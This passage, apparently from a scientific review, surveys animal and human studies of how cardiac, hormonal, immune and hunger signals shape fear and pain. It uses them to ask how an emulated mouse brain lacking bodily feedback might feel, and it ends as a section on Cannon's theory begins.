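The first test was whether mice would avoid the pacing. Sixteen paced mice and 16 controls explored a two-sided box for 20 minutes, and the light flashed only while a mouse was on one particular side. Animals usually learn to avoid places where something unpleasant happens to them. The paced mice spent as much time on that side as the controls did, and moved at about the same speed. Pacing also made no difference to how the mice reacted to a hot plate.

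The same mice behaved differently in an elevated plus maze, a raised platform with two walled arms and two exposed ones. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, with pacing only in the middle five. During those five minutes, the paced mice spent significantly less time in the exposed arms than the controls did, which is a sign of anxiety.

In an open arena, nine paced mice also avoided the centre more than five controls did, but this result is less secure. For the test of whether the two groups changed differently over the session, the paper reports F(2,24) = 1.531 with P = 0.024. That F gives a P of about 0.24, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.

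The last test examined whether thirsty mice would risk a shock for water. Over two to three weeks, the mice learned to press a lever 50 times for small amounts of water. On the first test day every press was safe, and the eight paced mice pressed as readily as the eight controls. On the second day, five of the 50 presses brought a mild one-second foot shock instead of water. The controls kept pressing at about the same rate. The paced mice slowed down and waited longer after each shock before pressing again, and three of the eight never finished. Controls became similarly reluctant only when the team raised the share of shocks to 30 percent.

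### What pacing did and did not change

Fast pacing did not seem unpleasant in itself and did not alter the response to heat, but it made mice more cautious when there was something to fear. A fast heartbeat can therefore amplify fear, at least when there are other signs of danger. Hsueh's team presented this as a test of the theory, associated with William James, that bodily changes help to produce emotions.

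The experiment gives no reason to think that pain requires a heartbeat. Every mouse had a heartbeat, and the mice whose hearts were paced faster reacted normally to the hot plate. But that test measures a reaction to brief heat, so it could have missed a change in how unpleasant the heat felt or in longer-lasting pain. In the lever task, the paced mice might have hesitated because the shocks hurt them more. More intense pain cannot explain the maze result, because the maze involved no shocks.

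Nor does the experiment show what would happen if the signal from the heart were missing. Let A(s) be a mouse's anxiety in a risky place when its brain receives the cardiac signal s. Hsueh and colleagues found that

A(900 beats per minute) > A(natural heartbeat)

This gives no information about A(no signal). Without the signal, anxiety might fall, or it might stay the same if only unusually fast beats have an effect. It might also rise if the brain treats any large departure from the normal signal as a threat. The light could not slow the heart below its natural rate, so the team could not test the effect of a slower heartbeat. In their commentary *Cardiac optogenetics*, Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023) call the technique "rather coarse" and treat slowing the heart as a task for future research.

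In a control experiment, the team paced mouse hearts at 660 beats per minute, which is within the normal range for an active mouse, and spaced the flashes irregularly to make the rhythm more variable. These mice behaved like controls in the maze and the arena, so neither artificial beats at this rate nor an irregular rhythm was enough to cause anxiety. Talbot's mice averaged 642 beats per minute on the day of their transmitter surgery, close to the rate that had no effect. An emulation that lacked such a modest rise might therefore lose little of the fear that cardiac feedback adds. But a natural rise often comes with higher blood pressure, while pacing lowers it, so the two may feel different to the animal.

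### The posterior insula

To find out which brain regions responded, Hsueh and colleagues paced the hearts of mice for 15 minutes and permanently labelled the neurons that had been active. Compared with controls, the nine paced mice had more labelled cells in the insula, the prefrontal cortex and the brainstem, but not in the areas for vision and hearing. The team then recorded from individual neurons in awake mice and found that average firing in the posterior (rear) insula rose during five seconds of pacing and returned to normal afterwards. The recordings covered several hundred neurons but came from only three paced mice and two controls.

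A region can respond to a fast heartbeat without affecting behaviour, so the team inhibited the posterior insula while pacing the heart. They used a second light-sensitive channel, which silences neurons, and repeated the lever task with six mice in each group. On the day with shocks, only one of the six paced mice with a working insula completed all 50 presses. All six with an inhibited insula did so, and after a shock they returned to the lever almost as quickly as they had on the day without shocks. They still pressed more slowly than on that day, so inhibiting the insula did not fully reverse the effect of pacing. It also made paced mice spend more time in the exposed arms of the maze.

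Pacing had also activated the medial prefrontal cortex, but paced mice still stopped pressing when that region was inhibited.

In another control, which matters more for an emulation, the team inhibited the posterior insula in mice with a natural heartbeat. These mice were no bolder in the maze, and a 30 percent risk of shocks still suppressed their lever pressing, so ordinary caution did not depend on this region in these tests. If the posterior insula is the main route by which the heartbeat affects fear, an emulated mouse without a heart could probably still be afraid. However, the insula receives signals from many organs, so inhibiting it differs from removing only the heartbeat signal.

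### Other explanations and later work

Hsueh and colleagues could not say whether the brain detected the pacing through baroreceptors or other sensory nerves. They doubted that lower blood pressure caused the anxiety, because drugs that lower it tend to have a calming effect or none. The light also made the heart's lower chambers beat without the usual signal from the upper ones, so the brain received feedback from abnormal beats.

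Pacing can affect more than the heart. Kaminosono, Kambe and colleagues (2023), in *The physiological response during optogenetic-based cardiac pacing in awake freely moving mice*, independently developed a similar pacemaker and found that pacing indirectly affected breathing rhythm. They saw no abnormal behaviour but did not test for anxiety, so their work confirms that the technique is feasible but does not show whether it makes mice fearful. In 2026, *Noninvasive optogenetic induction of cardiac arrhythmias alters systemic hemodynamics in mice* reported that irregular pacing changed blood flow in the cortex. Some of the brain's response could therefore come from changes in its blood supply rather than from sensory nerves, so giving an emulation only the nerve signal might not reproduce the whole effect.

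*Neurocardiology* proposes that Hsueh's findings could help explain why depression is common in people with atrial fibrillation, a lasting disorder of heart rhythm. The mouse results offer limited support for this, because irregular beats at a normal rate had no effect, and mice paced fast for an hour every other day for two weeks showed no lasting change in anxiety.

### When the heart slows during fear

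Frightened mice often freeze, and their hearts slow down when they do. Klein, Dolensek and colleagues (2021), in *Fear balance is maintained by bodily feedback to the insular cortex*, studied how this slowing affects the brain. They taught mice to associate a tone with a foot shock, then played the tone repeatedly without the shock. Mice normally freeze less and less as the tone is repeated, a process called extinction.

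When the mice froze, activity in the insula fell along with their heart rate. The most fearful mice froze more often and for longer. Their insula became less active during the tone, while in less fearful mice it became more active. The researchers concluded that a slower heartbeat dampens the brain's response to the threat.

To disrupt this feedback, they stimulated the vagus nerve during the tone. The insula now became more active when a mouse froze. Stimulation slowed extinction in the four mice that had been most fearful to begin with and sped it up in the four least fearful, compared with similar mice that had no stimulation. Inhibiting the insula produced the same pattern in larger groups. The posterior insula therefore doesn't simply amplify fear, as Hsueh's experiments alone might suggest it does.

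These results suggest that if an emulated mouse were very frightened, clamping its cardiac signal at a constant rate might keep it frightened for longer. If the mouse froze, the signal could not slow down and dampen the response in the insula. But the experiment did not test a constant signal. It stimulated the vagus nerve, which adds artificial activity, and its groups were very small.

Work on rats conflicts with the result for fearful mice. *Effects of vagus nerve stimulation on extinction of conditioned fear* describes severely stressed rats that remained afraid of a tone after 11 days of extinction training. Vagus nerve stimulation reversed this fear. The studies differed in the stimulation, the species and how the animals became fearful, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

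### Adding and removing signals from the vagus nerve

Researchers have come closest to removing fast bodily feedback from an otherwise healthy animal in experiments on the vagus nerve. The results vary with the fibres involved. The table draws on *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, a review of rodent studies by Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma (2026), and covers only animals without an added disease or stress.

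| Intervention | Change in signals | Anxiety-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve | Adds activity in fibres from many organs, and in some that lead to the organs | Fell |
| Activation of sensory fibres from the stomach and upper intestine | Adds signals from the upper gut | Rose |
| Cutting sensory fibres from below the diaphragm | Removes signals from the abdomen | Fell |
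| Destroying sensory fibres from the gut with a toxin | Removes signals from the gut | Fell, mainly in males |
| Cutting the vagus nerve in the neck | Removes signals from many organs, and some commands to them | Rose |

Cutting the nerve in the neck interrupts signals from the heart and lungs as well as the gut, which may be why it has the opposite effect to cutting fibres in the abdomen. It also interrupts the brain's signals to those organs, so the result cannot be attributed to lost feedback alone.

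The experiments on the stomach and upper intestine are the most selective. Krieger, Asker and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Pathway for Gut Feelings*, put an engineered receptor in the nerve fibres that carry signals from these organs in rats, so that a drug could switch the fibres on or off. Switching them on made the rats avoid exposed places and wait longer before trying a new food, but did not make them startle more at a loud noise. Rats that had just eaten after a night without food were more anxious than rats that were still fasting. Switching the fibres off reduced anxiety in the fed rats but not in the fasting ones, presumably because an empty stomach sends few signals to block. The effect of a missing input may therefore depend on what the organ would have been signalling.

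Removing feedback can also change two kinds of fear in opposite directions. *Ascending Vagal Sensory and Central Noradrenergic Pathways Modulate Retrieval of Passive Avoidance* cites a study of rats that had lost vagal sensory fibres. They were less wary of things that rats naturally avoid, but they froze for longer when they heard a tone they had learned to fear. A researcher who used only a maze test or only the tone would see just one of these changes and misjudge how the animal's fear had changed overall.

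Feedback from breathing seems to work differently. According to *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, the rhythm of breathing helps mice stay frozen in fear by driving activity in the prefrontal cortex, but it does not make them start freezing. An emulation without lungs might therefore freeze normally at first but stop too soon, while one without vagal signals might freeze for too long. Nobody can yet predict the effect of losing both.

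### Fear and pain within a single heartbeat

In humans, researchers can study cardiac feedback without changing the heart rate. Baroreceptors fire most strongly shortly after the heart contracts (systole) and fire less while it refills (diastole). If a stimulus has a different effect in these two phases, signals from the heart are a likely reason. In *Baroreceptor activation attenuates attentional effects on pain-evoked potentials*, for example, researchers gave painful shocks either at the spike in the heart's electrical signal that precedes a contraction or 300 milliseconds later. They inferred baroreceptor activity from this timing rather than recording it.

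Fearful images sometimes have a stronger effect at systole. In *Cardiac Signals Facilitate the Breakthrough to Awareness of Emotional Stimuli*, Ozturk, McFadyen and Azevedo (2025) showed faces to one eye of each of 60 people. Patterns flashing in the other eye kept the faces out of awareness for several seconds. Fearful faces became visible sooner when they appeared at systole, but neutral faces did not. The timing did not affect how accurately people identified the expressions.

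Other experiments have not found the same advantage. In *Impaired cardiac modulation in patients with functional seizures*, patients and healthy volunteers rated fearful faces as equally intense in both phases of the heartbeat, contrary to an influential 2014 study. *No cardiac phase bias for threat-related distance perception under naturalistic conditions* used virtual reality and found that the phase did not affect how close threatening animals seemed. If the heartbeat sharpens threat perception, the effect may not extend far beyond faces and brief flashes.

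*Feeling in Control* summarises evidence that signals at systole tend to dampen pain and touch, even though they can make fearful images easier to detect. *Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing* reports a similar split in brain imaging. Activity linked to blood pressure was lower in the insula and higher in the amygdala when people received electric shocks at systole than when they received them at diastole.

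If each pulse briefly dampens pain, an emulation with no baroreceptor signal would lose that relief, and an injury might hurt slightly more. The effect is probably small. In a similar experiment on touch, *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* found that 37 people detected 52.4 percent of weak stimuli at diastole and 49.5 percent at systole. These experiments also compare two moments in people whose hearts are always beating, so they don't show what happens when the signal is missing altogether. A brain that had never received it, or had gone without it for days, might adapt.

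### Raising the heart rate with a drug

Isoproterenol is a drug similar to adrenaline that speeds up the heart within about a minute and barely enters the brain. In *Association of Generalized Anxiety Disorder With Autonomic Hypersensitivity*, Teed, Feinstein and colleagues (2022) gave it to 29 women with generalised anxiety disorder and 29 without. Each woman received two low doses, two high doses and two infusions of salt water in random order, and neither she nor the researchers knew which was which.

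The low dose raised heart rate by an average of 13 beats per minute in the anxious women and 7 in the others. The anxious women also felt their heartbeat more strongly and rated their anxiety roughly one point higher on an 11-point scale. At the high dose, the two groups' heart rates no longer differed significantly, but the anxious women still rated their anxiety 1.2 points higher. So a similar bodily response can accompany different amounts of anxiety, as it did in Hsueh's mice in safe and risky places.

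The high dose activated the insula in both groups. Teed and colleagues had expected a stronger response there in the anxious women but did not find one. The low dose reduced activity in part of the anxious women's prefrontal cortex. Hsueh's experiments in mice had suggested that the insula, rather than the prefrontal cortex, turned a fast heartbeat into caution. The human trial did not inhibit either region, so it could not test which one mattered.

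The women could also feel their hearts pounding, and some may have worried about what it meant. Isoproterenol changes breathing too, so they had other new sensations besides the heartbeat. A trial that slowed the heart would come closer to testing the loss of its signal, but propranolol, a drug commonly used to slow the heart, may also act directly on the nervous system.

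## Experiments that change stress hormones, immune signals and hunger

Signals from the heart reach the brain in a fraction of a second, but most other bodily feedback travels in the blood and takes minutes to days to change, which makes it easier to control. A surgeon can remove the gland that makes a hormone, and a pump can then supply the hormone at a steady rate. These experiments resemble an emulation's situation more closely than cardiac pacing does, because removing a gland is like leaving out an input, and a steady infusion is like clamping the input at a fixed level. The animals still had the rest of their bodies, though, so any conclusion about emulations is an inference.

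### How corticosterone acts on the brain

The brain's high-affinity receptors for corticosterone are called mineralocorticoid receptors and are plentiful in the hippocampus. The other type, with about a tenth of the affinity, are glucocorticoid receptors, which most types of cell have. The share of receptors that the hormone occupies depends on its level, C, and on K, the level at which it occupies half of them:

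occupancy = C / (C + K)

Suppose K is 1 for mineralocorticoid receptors and 10 for glucocorticoid receptors, in arbitrary units. The table shows the result for three invented hormone levels.

| State of the mouse | Corticosterone level | Mineralocorticoid receptors occupied | Glucocorticoid receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corticosterone | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm | 4 | 80% | 29% |
| Frightened | 40 | 98% | 80% |

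Fright has little effect on the mineralocorticoid receptors, which are already nearly full, but almost triples the occupancy of the glucocorticoid receptors. Clamping the stress hormone at its calm level would therefore leave too few glucocorticoid receptors occupied after an injury.

Corticosterone also ends its own release through glucocorticoid receptors, which reduce CRH production in the paraventricular nucleus and ACTH production in the pituitary.

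### Stress signalling without adrenal glands

Removing a rat's adrenal glands (adrenalectomy) ends this feedback. Neurons in the paraventricular nucleus then make more CRH and vasopressin, a second hormone that stimulates the pituitary. ACTH rises to several times its normal level. A modest, steady dose of corticosterone reverses much of this.

An emulation with no corticosterone might therefore have overactive CRH neurons even if nothing had harmed it. Clamping corticosterone at its resting level would probably prevent most of this overactivity, though the neurons might still take longer to settle after a shock, as they did in Kim's mice on metyrapone.

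It is less clear that the emulation would feel worse. These CRH neurons mainly drive the pituitary, which a brain-only emulation lacks. In the central amygdala, where CRH contributes to fear and anxiety, corticosterone instead increases CRH production. Removing corticosterone could therefore strengthen stress signalling in the hypothalamus and weaken it in the amygdala.

Adrenalectomy also removes most of the adrenaline in the blood and aldosterone, a hormone that helps the body retain salt, so researchers usually give the animals salt water to keep them alive. Because several things change at once, the best evidence that losing corticosterone caused an effect is that replacing corticosterone alone reverses it.

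### Fear and the memory of fear

Corticosterone released after a frightening event helps the brain store a memory of it. Rats without adrenal glands can freeze normally soon after a shock but tend to freeze less when put back in the same box the next day. Replacing the hormone restores the memory. Removing the glands has less effect on their memory of a tone that came before the shock, so the hormone seems to matter most for memories of places, which depend heavily on the hippocampus.

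An emulated mouse without corticosterone might therefore find a shock just as frightening but be less afraid of the box a day later. A researcher who judged the shock by how much the mouse froze the next day would underestimate how bad it had been. If the emulation ran for a long time, weaker memories might also spare the mouse some fear.

### Pain without adrenal glands

The effect of corticosterone on pain depends on the kind of injury. In *Pituitary-Adrenocortical Responses to Persistent Noxious Stimuli in the Awake Rat*, Taylor, Akana and colleagues (1998) injected rats in one hind paw with dilute formalin, an irritant. ACTH and corticosterone rose more than in control rats, which were restrained and injected with salt water. The difference was clearest late in the test, when the control rats' hormones had returned to normal, so handling alone could not explain it.

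The team then removed the adrenal glands from some rats and gave others enough dexamethasone, a synthetic hormone, to saturate their glucocorticoid receptors. Neither treatment changed the rats' pain behaviour or the rise in heart rate and blood pressure. In this test, pain signals raised corticosterone, but corticosterone had no detectable effect on the response to pain. An emulation without the hormone would lack one marker of pain, but it might respond the same way to a brief injury of this kind.

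Removing the adrenal glands had a large effect on sensitivity to touch after a nerve injury. In *Glucocorticoid regulation of ATP release from spinal astrocytes underlies diurnal exacerbation*, Koyanagi, Kusunose and colleagues (2016) tied off part of the sciatic nerve in mice and measured the lightest touch that made the mice pull the paw away. In mice with adrenal glands, the injured paw became sensitive to touch, especially from late in the light period to early in the dark period, when corticosterone was highest. Male mice without adrenal glands did not become more sensitive at any time in the three weeks after the injury.

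Three days after the injury, the researchers began a continuous infusion of corticosterone in some of the mice without adrenal glands. The injured paw became as sensitive as it was at the most sensitive time of day in mice with adrenal glands, and it stayed that way around the clock. The other paw's sensitivity did not change. The infusion in effect clamped the hormone at a constant level, which restored the injured paw's sensitivity but not its daily rhythm.

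Koyanagi and colleagues traced this effect to the spinal cord. Corticosterone caused astrocytes, a type of support cell, to release more ATP, which cells use as both fuel and a signal. The ATP acted on microglia, the cord's immune cells, through a receptor called P2Y12. Drugs that blocked this receptor in the cord stopped corticosterone from making the paw sensitive. After adrenalectomy, the microglia still multiplied on the injured side and switched on genes linked to nerve pain, so the damage had still affected the cord.

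Taylor's team may have found no effect because of timing. A formalin test usually lasts about an hour, whereas Koyanagi's team saw cultured astrocytes release more ATP after four hours of corticosterone. Or the hormone may matter only after nerve damage. Koyanagi's team measured a withdrawal reflex, so their result does not show that mice without adrenal glands felt no pain from the injury.

Losing the adrenal glands seems to make pain from joint inflammation worse. *Role of endogenous glucocorticoids in hyperalgesia and edema in old arthritic rats* (2003) describes old rats with arthritis and no adrenal glands. Their average pain sensitivity on the 14th day was 0.95 on the study's scale, compared with zero in rats given dexamethasone daily. Celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, did not reverse the effects of adrenalectomy. This is probably because the body's own glucocorticoids restrain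 inflammation, although dexamethasone is a much stronger anti-inflammatory than corticosterone, rats' main natural glucocorticoid.

Adding hormones also has mixed effects. In *Glucocorticoid-Mediated Enhancement of Glutamatergic Transmission May Outweigh Anti-Inflammatory Effects* (Le Coz, Anton and Hanesch, 2014), rats given daily dexamethasone were more sensitive than untreated rats for the first week after a nerve injury. In *Antinociception induced by chronic glucocorticoid treatment is correlated to local modulation* (Pinto-Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues, 2009), rats given either corticosterone or dexamethasone for three weeks responded less to painful stimuli than controls did. By the fourth week, the rats on corticosterone had returned to normal, but those on dexamethasone had not.

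Koyanagi's mechanism is in the spinal cord, and inflammation starts in the joint, so a brain-only emulation includes neither. A programmer would have to supply the signals that the cord sends to the brain. If those signals were recorded from a nerve-injured mouse with adrenal glands, they would already reflect its corticosterone, and the pain signals would probably be stronger in a recording made at dusk than at dawn. Changing the hormone level in the emulated brain would not alter the recorded signals.

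### How cytokines reach the brain

Cytokines can affect the brain through the blood or through nerves. From the blood, they can act on the area postrema and on cells lining the brain's blood vessels, which respond by making prostaglandin E2.

Macrophages (a type of immune cell) beside these vessels have receptors for interleukin-1β (IL-1β), a cytokine that can cause sickness behaviour by itself. In *Brain Perivascular Macrophages Do Not Mediate Interleukin-1-Induced Sickness Behavior in Rats*, Chaskiel, Dantzer and Konsman (2021) tested whether these macrophages mediate this behaviour. They used a toxin attached to IL-1β to kill brain cells that had the receptor, then gave the rats more IL-1β. They concluded that the macrophages did not mediate the behaviour.

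The nerve route runs mainly through the vagus. According to *Neural representation of cytokines by vagal sensory neurons*, these neurons have receptors for cytokines and other immune substances. Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses*, monitored 423 of them in living mice while injecting cytokines into the abdomen. Cytokines that promote inflammation activated 21 neurons, and interleukin-10 (IL-10), which reduces it, activated 11 others. The vagus therefore carries at least two separate immune signals, and a single "inflammation level" in an emulation would represent them only crudely.

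The team also injected mice with LPS, the bacterial component used in the sickness experiments, and recorded activity in the nucleus of the solitary tract. Activity rose as the immune response developed. In mice with the vagus nerve cut below the diaphragm, the rise in activity was about 80 percent smaller and did not differ significantly from the response to salt water. LPS did not activate vagal neurons directly, and it had no effect on the nucleus in mice lacking a protein that immune cells need to respond to LPS. The brain was therefore responding to the immune reaction rather than to LPS itself.

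### Cutting the vagus nerve

If immune signals in the vagus make animals feel ill, cutting the nerve should reduce sickness behaviour while the inflammation continues, and some experiments have found this. *Gut-Brain Axis*, a review of links between the gut and mental health, reports that cutting the vagus reduces several effects of LPS in rodents, including the drop in general activity two hours after injection and changes in social behaviour and motivation to obtain food. IL-1β still rises in the blood, and in rats also in the brain, so some immune signals must take another route.

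In *Gastric vagal afferent signaling to the basolateral amygdala mediates anxiety-like behaviors*, researchers cut the vagal branches to the stomach in mice two weeks before inducing colitis. These mice lost as much weight as other mice with colitis, and their colons were just as damaged, but they showed less anxiety-like behaviour. The disease's effect on anxiety must therefore have depended partly on the nerve.

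In other experiments, cutting the nerve changed the inflammation too. In *A key role of the subdiaphragmatic vagus nerve in the depression-like phenotype*, LPS caused depression-like behaviour in mice with an intact vagus but not in mice with the vagus cut below the diaphragm. The mice with the cut nerve also had lower blood levels of two inflammatory cytokines. They may have behaved normally because their brains received no vagal signal, or because they were less ill.

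Cutting the vagus nerve does not always block the effects of LPS. *Peripheral and central compensatory mechanisms for impaired vagus nerve function* reports that cutting it did not prevent LPS from reducing movement and risk assessment in rats. The cut also reduced both in rats that received no LPS. An observer could therefore mistake the effects of a missing vagal signal for illness in a rat or an emulation.

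These studies suggest that an emulation without immune signals would lack one source of malaise (the general feeling of being ill) and some of the anxiety that accompanies inflammation. The colitis study is the strongest evidence, because the disease stayed the same. The benefit would probably be less for a small, clean wound, since LPS and colitis cause much more inflammation.

### How the brain limits inflammation

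The brain also sends signals that control inflammation. Jin and colleagues genetically labelled the neurons in the nucleus of the solitary tract that responded to LPS, a bacterial molecule that triggers inflammation, then silenced them in some mice before a second dose. This turned an ordinary immune response into a severe one. The inflammatory signal IL-1β reached about 800 picograms per millilitre of blood, compared with 200 in mice whose neurons were working, and the anti-inflammatory signal IL-10 reached only about 250, compared with 750.

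Activating the neurons had the opposite effect. Inflammatory cytokines fell by nearly 70 percent and IL-10 rose almost tenfold. The researchers then gave mice a dose of LPS that killed every untreated animal within four days. When they activated either a related group of neurons in the same nucleus or the vagal neurons that detect IL-10, about 90 percent of the mice survived. However, strong, lasting activation left mice infected with *Salmonella* carrying far more bacteria.

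These results seem to conflict with the finding that cutting the vagus lowered inflammatory cytokines. This may be because cutting the nerve blocks signals in both directions, including many unrelated to immunity, while Jin's team silenced selected neurons in the brainstem. The studies also used different doses of LPS. Either way, cutting the nerve is a poor model of an emulation that lacks only immune feedback.

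Brain-only emulations are also limited because they leave out glands outside the brain. Reynolds, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha-melanocyte-stimulating hormone contributes to an anti-inflammatory response to lipopolysaccharide*, studied mice that could not make the hormone α-MSH, most of which comes from the pituitary. A low dose of lipopolysaccharide (LPS) roughly halved movement in both these mice and normal mice, but the mice without the hormone had higher levels of inflammatory cytokines, and their body temperature fell nearly 2 °C further.

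Jin and colleagues measured cytokines, tissue damage and survival, not how the mice felt. But their work shows a risk in adding immune signals to an emulation. A programmer might simulate tissues that release cytokines after an injury but leave out the brain's control over that release. The cytokines could then rise well above the level in a living mouse, and the emulation might feel much sicker than the original animal would. Replaying cytokine levels recorded from a living mouse would avoid this, because that mouse's brain had already limited its inflammation.

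### Volunteers injected with endotoxin

Human volunteers can report whether inflammation makes them feel ill. In endotoxin trials, doctors inject healthy people with endotoxin (LPS) or salt water. A typical endotoxin dose is around one nanogram per kilogram of body weight. Jin and colleagues used about 100,000 times that dose in mice, which are far less sensitive to endotoxin.

Cytokines rise within an hour or two and return towards normal later the same day. While levels are high, volunteers given LPS tend to report lower mood, more tiredness and more anxiety than those given salt water. They also tend to become more sensitive to pain, particularly from pressure on a muscle, though this varies with the stimulus and the dose.

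These trials are better evidence about feelings than a mouse's reduced movement is. They support the idea that immune signals can worsen both mood and pain, and that an emulation without those signals might be spared some low mood and some pain. But LPS also raises body temperature, heart rate and cortisol, so the trials do not isolate the effect of cytokines on the brain. Volunteers who start to shiver may also guess which injection they received, and this could affect how they rate their mood.

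### Hunger and lasting pain

Although missing immune signals might make an emulation feel better, a missing hunger signal could make it feel worse. Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain* (2018) reports experiments by Alhadeff, Betley and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. The team deprived mice of food and injected a paw with formalin, which causes a few minutes of immediate pain and, after a pause, a longer period of inflammatory pain. Hungry mice licked the paw much less during the inflammatory period but reacted normally to the immediate pain.

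The hungry mice may have licked less only because they were busy looking for food, so the researchers tested whether mice would avoid a place where they had been in pain. Fed mice avoided it but hungry mice did not, which suggests that hunger made the pain less unpleasant rather than just changing how the mice behaved.

Hunger activates AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote eating. Activating these neurons artificially reduced inflammatory pain responses in the same way. AgRP neurons send axons to several brain regions, and the researchers activated each connection separately. Only the connection to the parabrachial complex, which involves about 300 neurons, suppressed the pain response, and it did so about as well as a painkiller. The neurons act there by releasing neuropeptide Y (NPY), which binds to Y1 receptors.

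All these neurons are inside the brain, so a brain-only emulation would contain the whole mechanism, though it would lack the bodily input that switches it on. The hunger experiments are therefore more directly relevant to an emulated brain than Koyanagi's work on the spinal cord.

A 2025 follow-up in *Nature* by Goldstein, Betley and colleagues examined the parabrachial neurons that have Y1 receptors. According to Penn Today, the university's news service, these neurons responded briefly to a painful stimulus but fired steadily in animals with lasting pain, even after outward signs of pain had faded. Thirst and fear also reduced lasting pain, and NPY again dampened the neurons' activity.

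Betley has proposed using these neurons as a biomarker for chronic pain. In an emulation, a researcher could read their activity directly, which might reveal lasting pain that corticosterone would miss even in a living animal. But the neurons could be especially hard to find in a scan that doesn't record gene activity, because they are scattered among many other cell types. The experiments also don't establish that steady firing always means felt pain.

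### What a fixed hunger signal would do

A programmer might clamp an emulation's hunger signals at the level of a well-fed mouse, perhaps out of kindness. Hunger could then never relieve the pain of a lasting inflammatory injury. The emulation would lose little relief if it modelled a mouse with free access to food, because such a mouse is seldom very hungry. It would lose more if it reproduced an experiment in which the original mice went without food.

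Fixing the signal at "hungry" might reduce the emulation's pain but leave it permanently hungry, so it would not be an obvious improvement. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* reports that mice avoided places and flavours associated with AgRP neuron activity and preferred those associated with its inhibition. The activity is therefore unpleasant in itself. In a living mouse, it falls rapidly at the sight or smell of food, but a fixed hunger signal would keep pushing it up however much the emulation appeared to eat.

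The outcome is harder to predict if an emulation receives no hunger signals at all. *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia* explains that low blood glucose and ghrelin, a stomach hormone, activate AgRP neurons, while leptin and GLP-1, a gut hormone, inhibit them. Such an emulation would have neither ghrelin nor leptin. It might be hungry, as mice without leptin are, but those mice still have the other signals.

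The fed state also varies. Mice that have fasted for a day, then eaten for two hours and have full stomachs, show less pain behaviour after formalin too. The body's own opioids contribute to the effect of fasting but not to the effect of the meal. A clamp based on a mouse that had just eaten a large meal might therefore keep some pain relief that a clamp based on an ordinary, well-fed mouse would lose.

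### Whether less feedback means less suffering

Hunger, fever and nausea all start with signals from the body, so an emulation without a body might suffer less from them. It would also lose the bodily feedback that can relieve suffering. Which effect is larger depends on what is happening to the animal. With an infection and no wound, the main change might be less malaise, but with an inflamed paw after a day without food, the loss of hunger's pain relief might matter more.

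The table gives the most likely effect of two settings for each signal. The entries are inferred from experiments on living animals, and none of the experiments measured the effect on an emulated brain.

| Feedback | If it is absent | If it is fixed at a healthy resting level | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosterone | Overactive CRH neurons in the hypothalamus; weaker memory of frightening places | Nearly normal at rest; slower recovery after stress | CRH may fall in the amygdala, and the clearest effect on pain arises in the spinal cord |
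| Immune signals | Less malaise, and less of the anxiety and pain sensitivity that inflammation causes | Much the same, because a healthy animal has low levels of inflammatory cytokines | Cutting the vagus removes other signals too, and sometimes changes the inflammation itself |
| Hunger signals | Possibly constant hunger, with some relief from lasting pain | No hunger, but no relief from lasting pain | Several hormones act on AgRP neurons in opposite directions |

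The effects may not be additive, because the signals influence one another. Corticosterone limits cytokine production, and animals without adrenal glands can die from doses of LPS that other animals survive. Food deprivation reduces inflammation in an injured paw, apparently through signals the vagus nerve carries to the body. An emulation with a simulated immune system but no corticosterone or vagal control could therefore feel worse than one with no immune signals.

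Inflammation may also alter hunger's effect on pain. In mice given LPS, a genetic marker of recent activity suggests that hunger no longer activates AgRP neurons normally, but direct recordings suggest that these neurons can keep firing even though the mice do not eat. If the neurons do keep firing, hunger might still relieve some of a sick, fasting mouse's pain. An emulation with hunger signals fixed at "fed" and no immune signals would have neither that relief nor the malaise.

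## Whether feeling depends on the body: theories and patients

Changing one bodily signal at a time can't show whether a brain would feel anything if it received no bodily signals at all. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1880s, though mostly about emotions such as fear and anger rather than pain. Their theories make different predictions for a brain without a body, and patients who have lost part of the link between brain and body allow a partial test.

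### James: emotion as the feeling of bodily change

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the American psychologist William James proposed that fear is our feeling of changes in the body. In his account, the sight of a bear causes these changes directly, whereas common sense holds that we see the bear, feel afraid and then tremble. His main argument was a thought experiment in which we imagine being afraid and then take away the racing heart, the shallow breathing and the weak limbs. He thought that only a cold judgement that the bear is dangerous would remain.

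On this theory, an emulated mouse with no bodily feedback might run from a cat without feeling afraid. Its brain would still send the commands that normally make the heart race, and James considered whether we might feel those outgoing commands instead of the signals that come back from the body. He thought the evidence favoured the returning signals. If he was wrong and we feel the outgoing commands, a brain-only emulation could keep its emotions.

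James also thought the voluntary muscles contribute continuously to emotion, so a mechanical body might restore some emotional feeling. He treated physical pain as a bodily sensation rather than an emotion. An emulated brain that received signals from a simulated wound could therefore still have the sensation, but without the fear and misery that usually come with it.

James said that a patient with no bodily sensation who still had strong emotions would refute his theory. He knew of one candidate, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had no feeling inside his body or on its surface and had only one working eye and one working ear. The boy had shown shame at soiling his bed and grief that he could no longer taste a favourite dish. His doctor, Adolf Strümpell, told James that he also got angry with the hospital attendants and feared punishment.

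James replied that the boy might have shown these emotions without feeling them, and that nobody had asked him whether he felt them. He conceded that his theory would be wrong if such a patient reported the same feelings as before. But he could not believe the feelings would be identical, because he thought losing the body's contribution must weaken them. This claim is more modest than his main thesis, since an emulation could still suffer if lost feedback only weakens emotion.

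Another of James's cases suggests that losing bodily feeling may itself be distressing. A woman who no longer felt the air when she breathed, and whose skin had lost some sensitivity, said she took no pleasure in food, music or her children. James quoted her as an example of emotional insensibility, yet she also described her life as torture and said she suffered constantly. She may have had severe depression, so her case does not show what lost sensation does by itself.

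### Cannon: emotion without the organs

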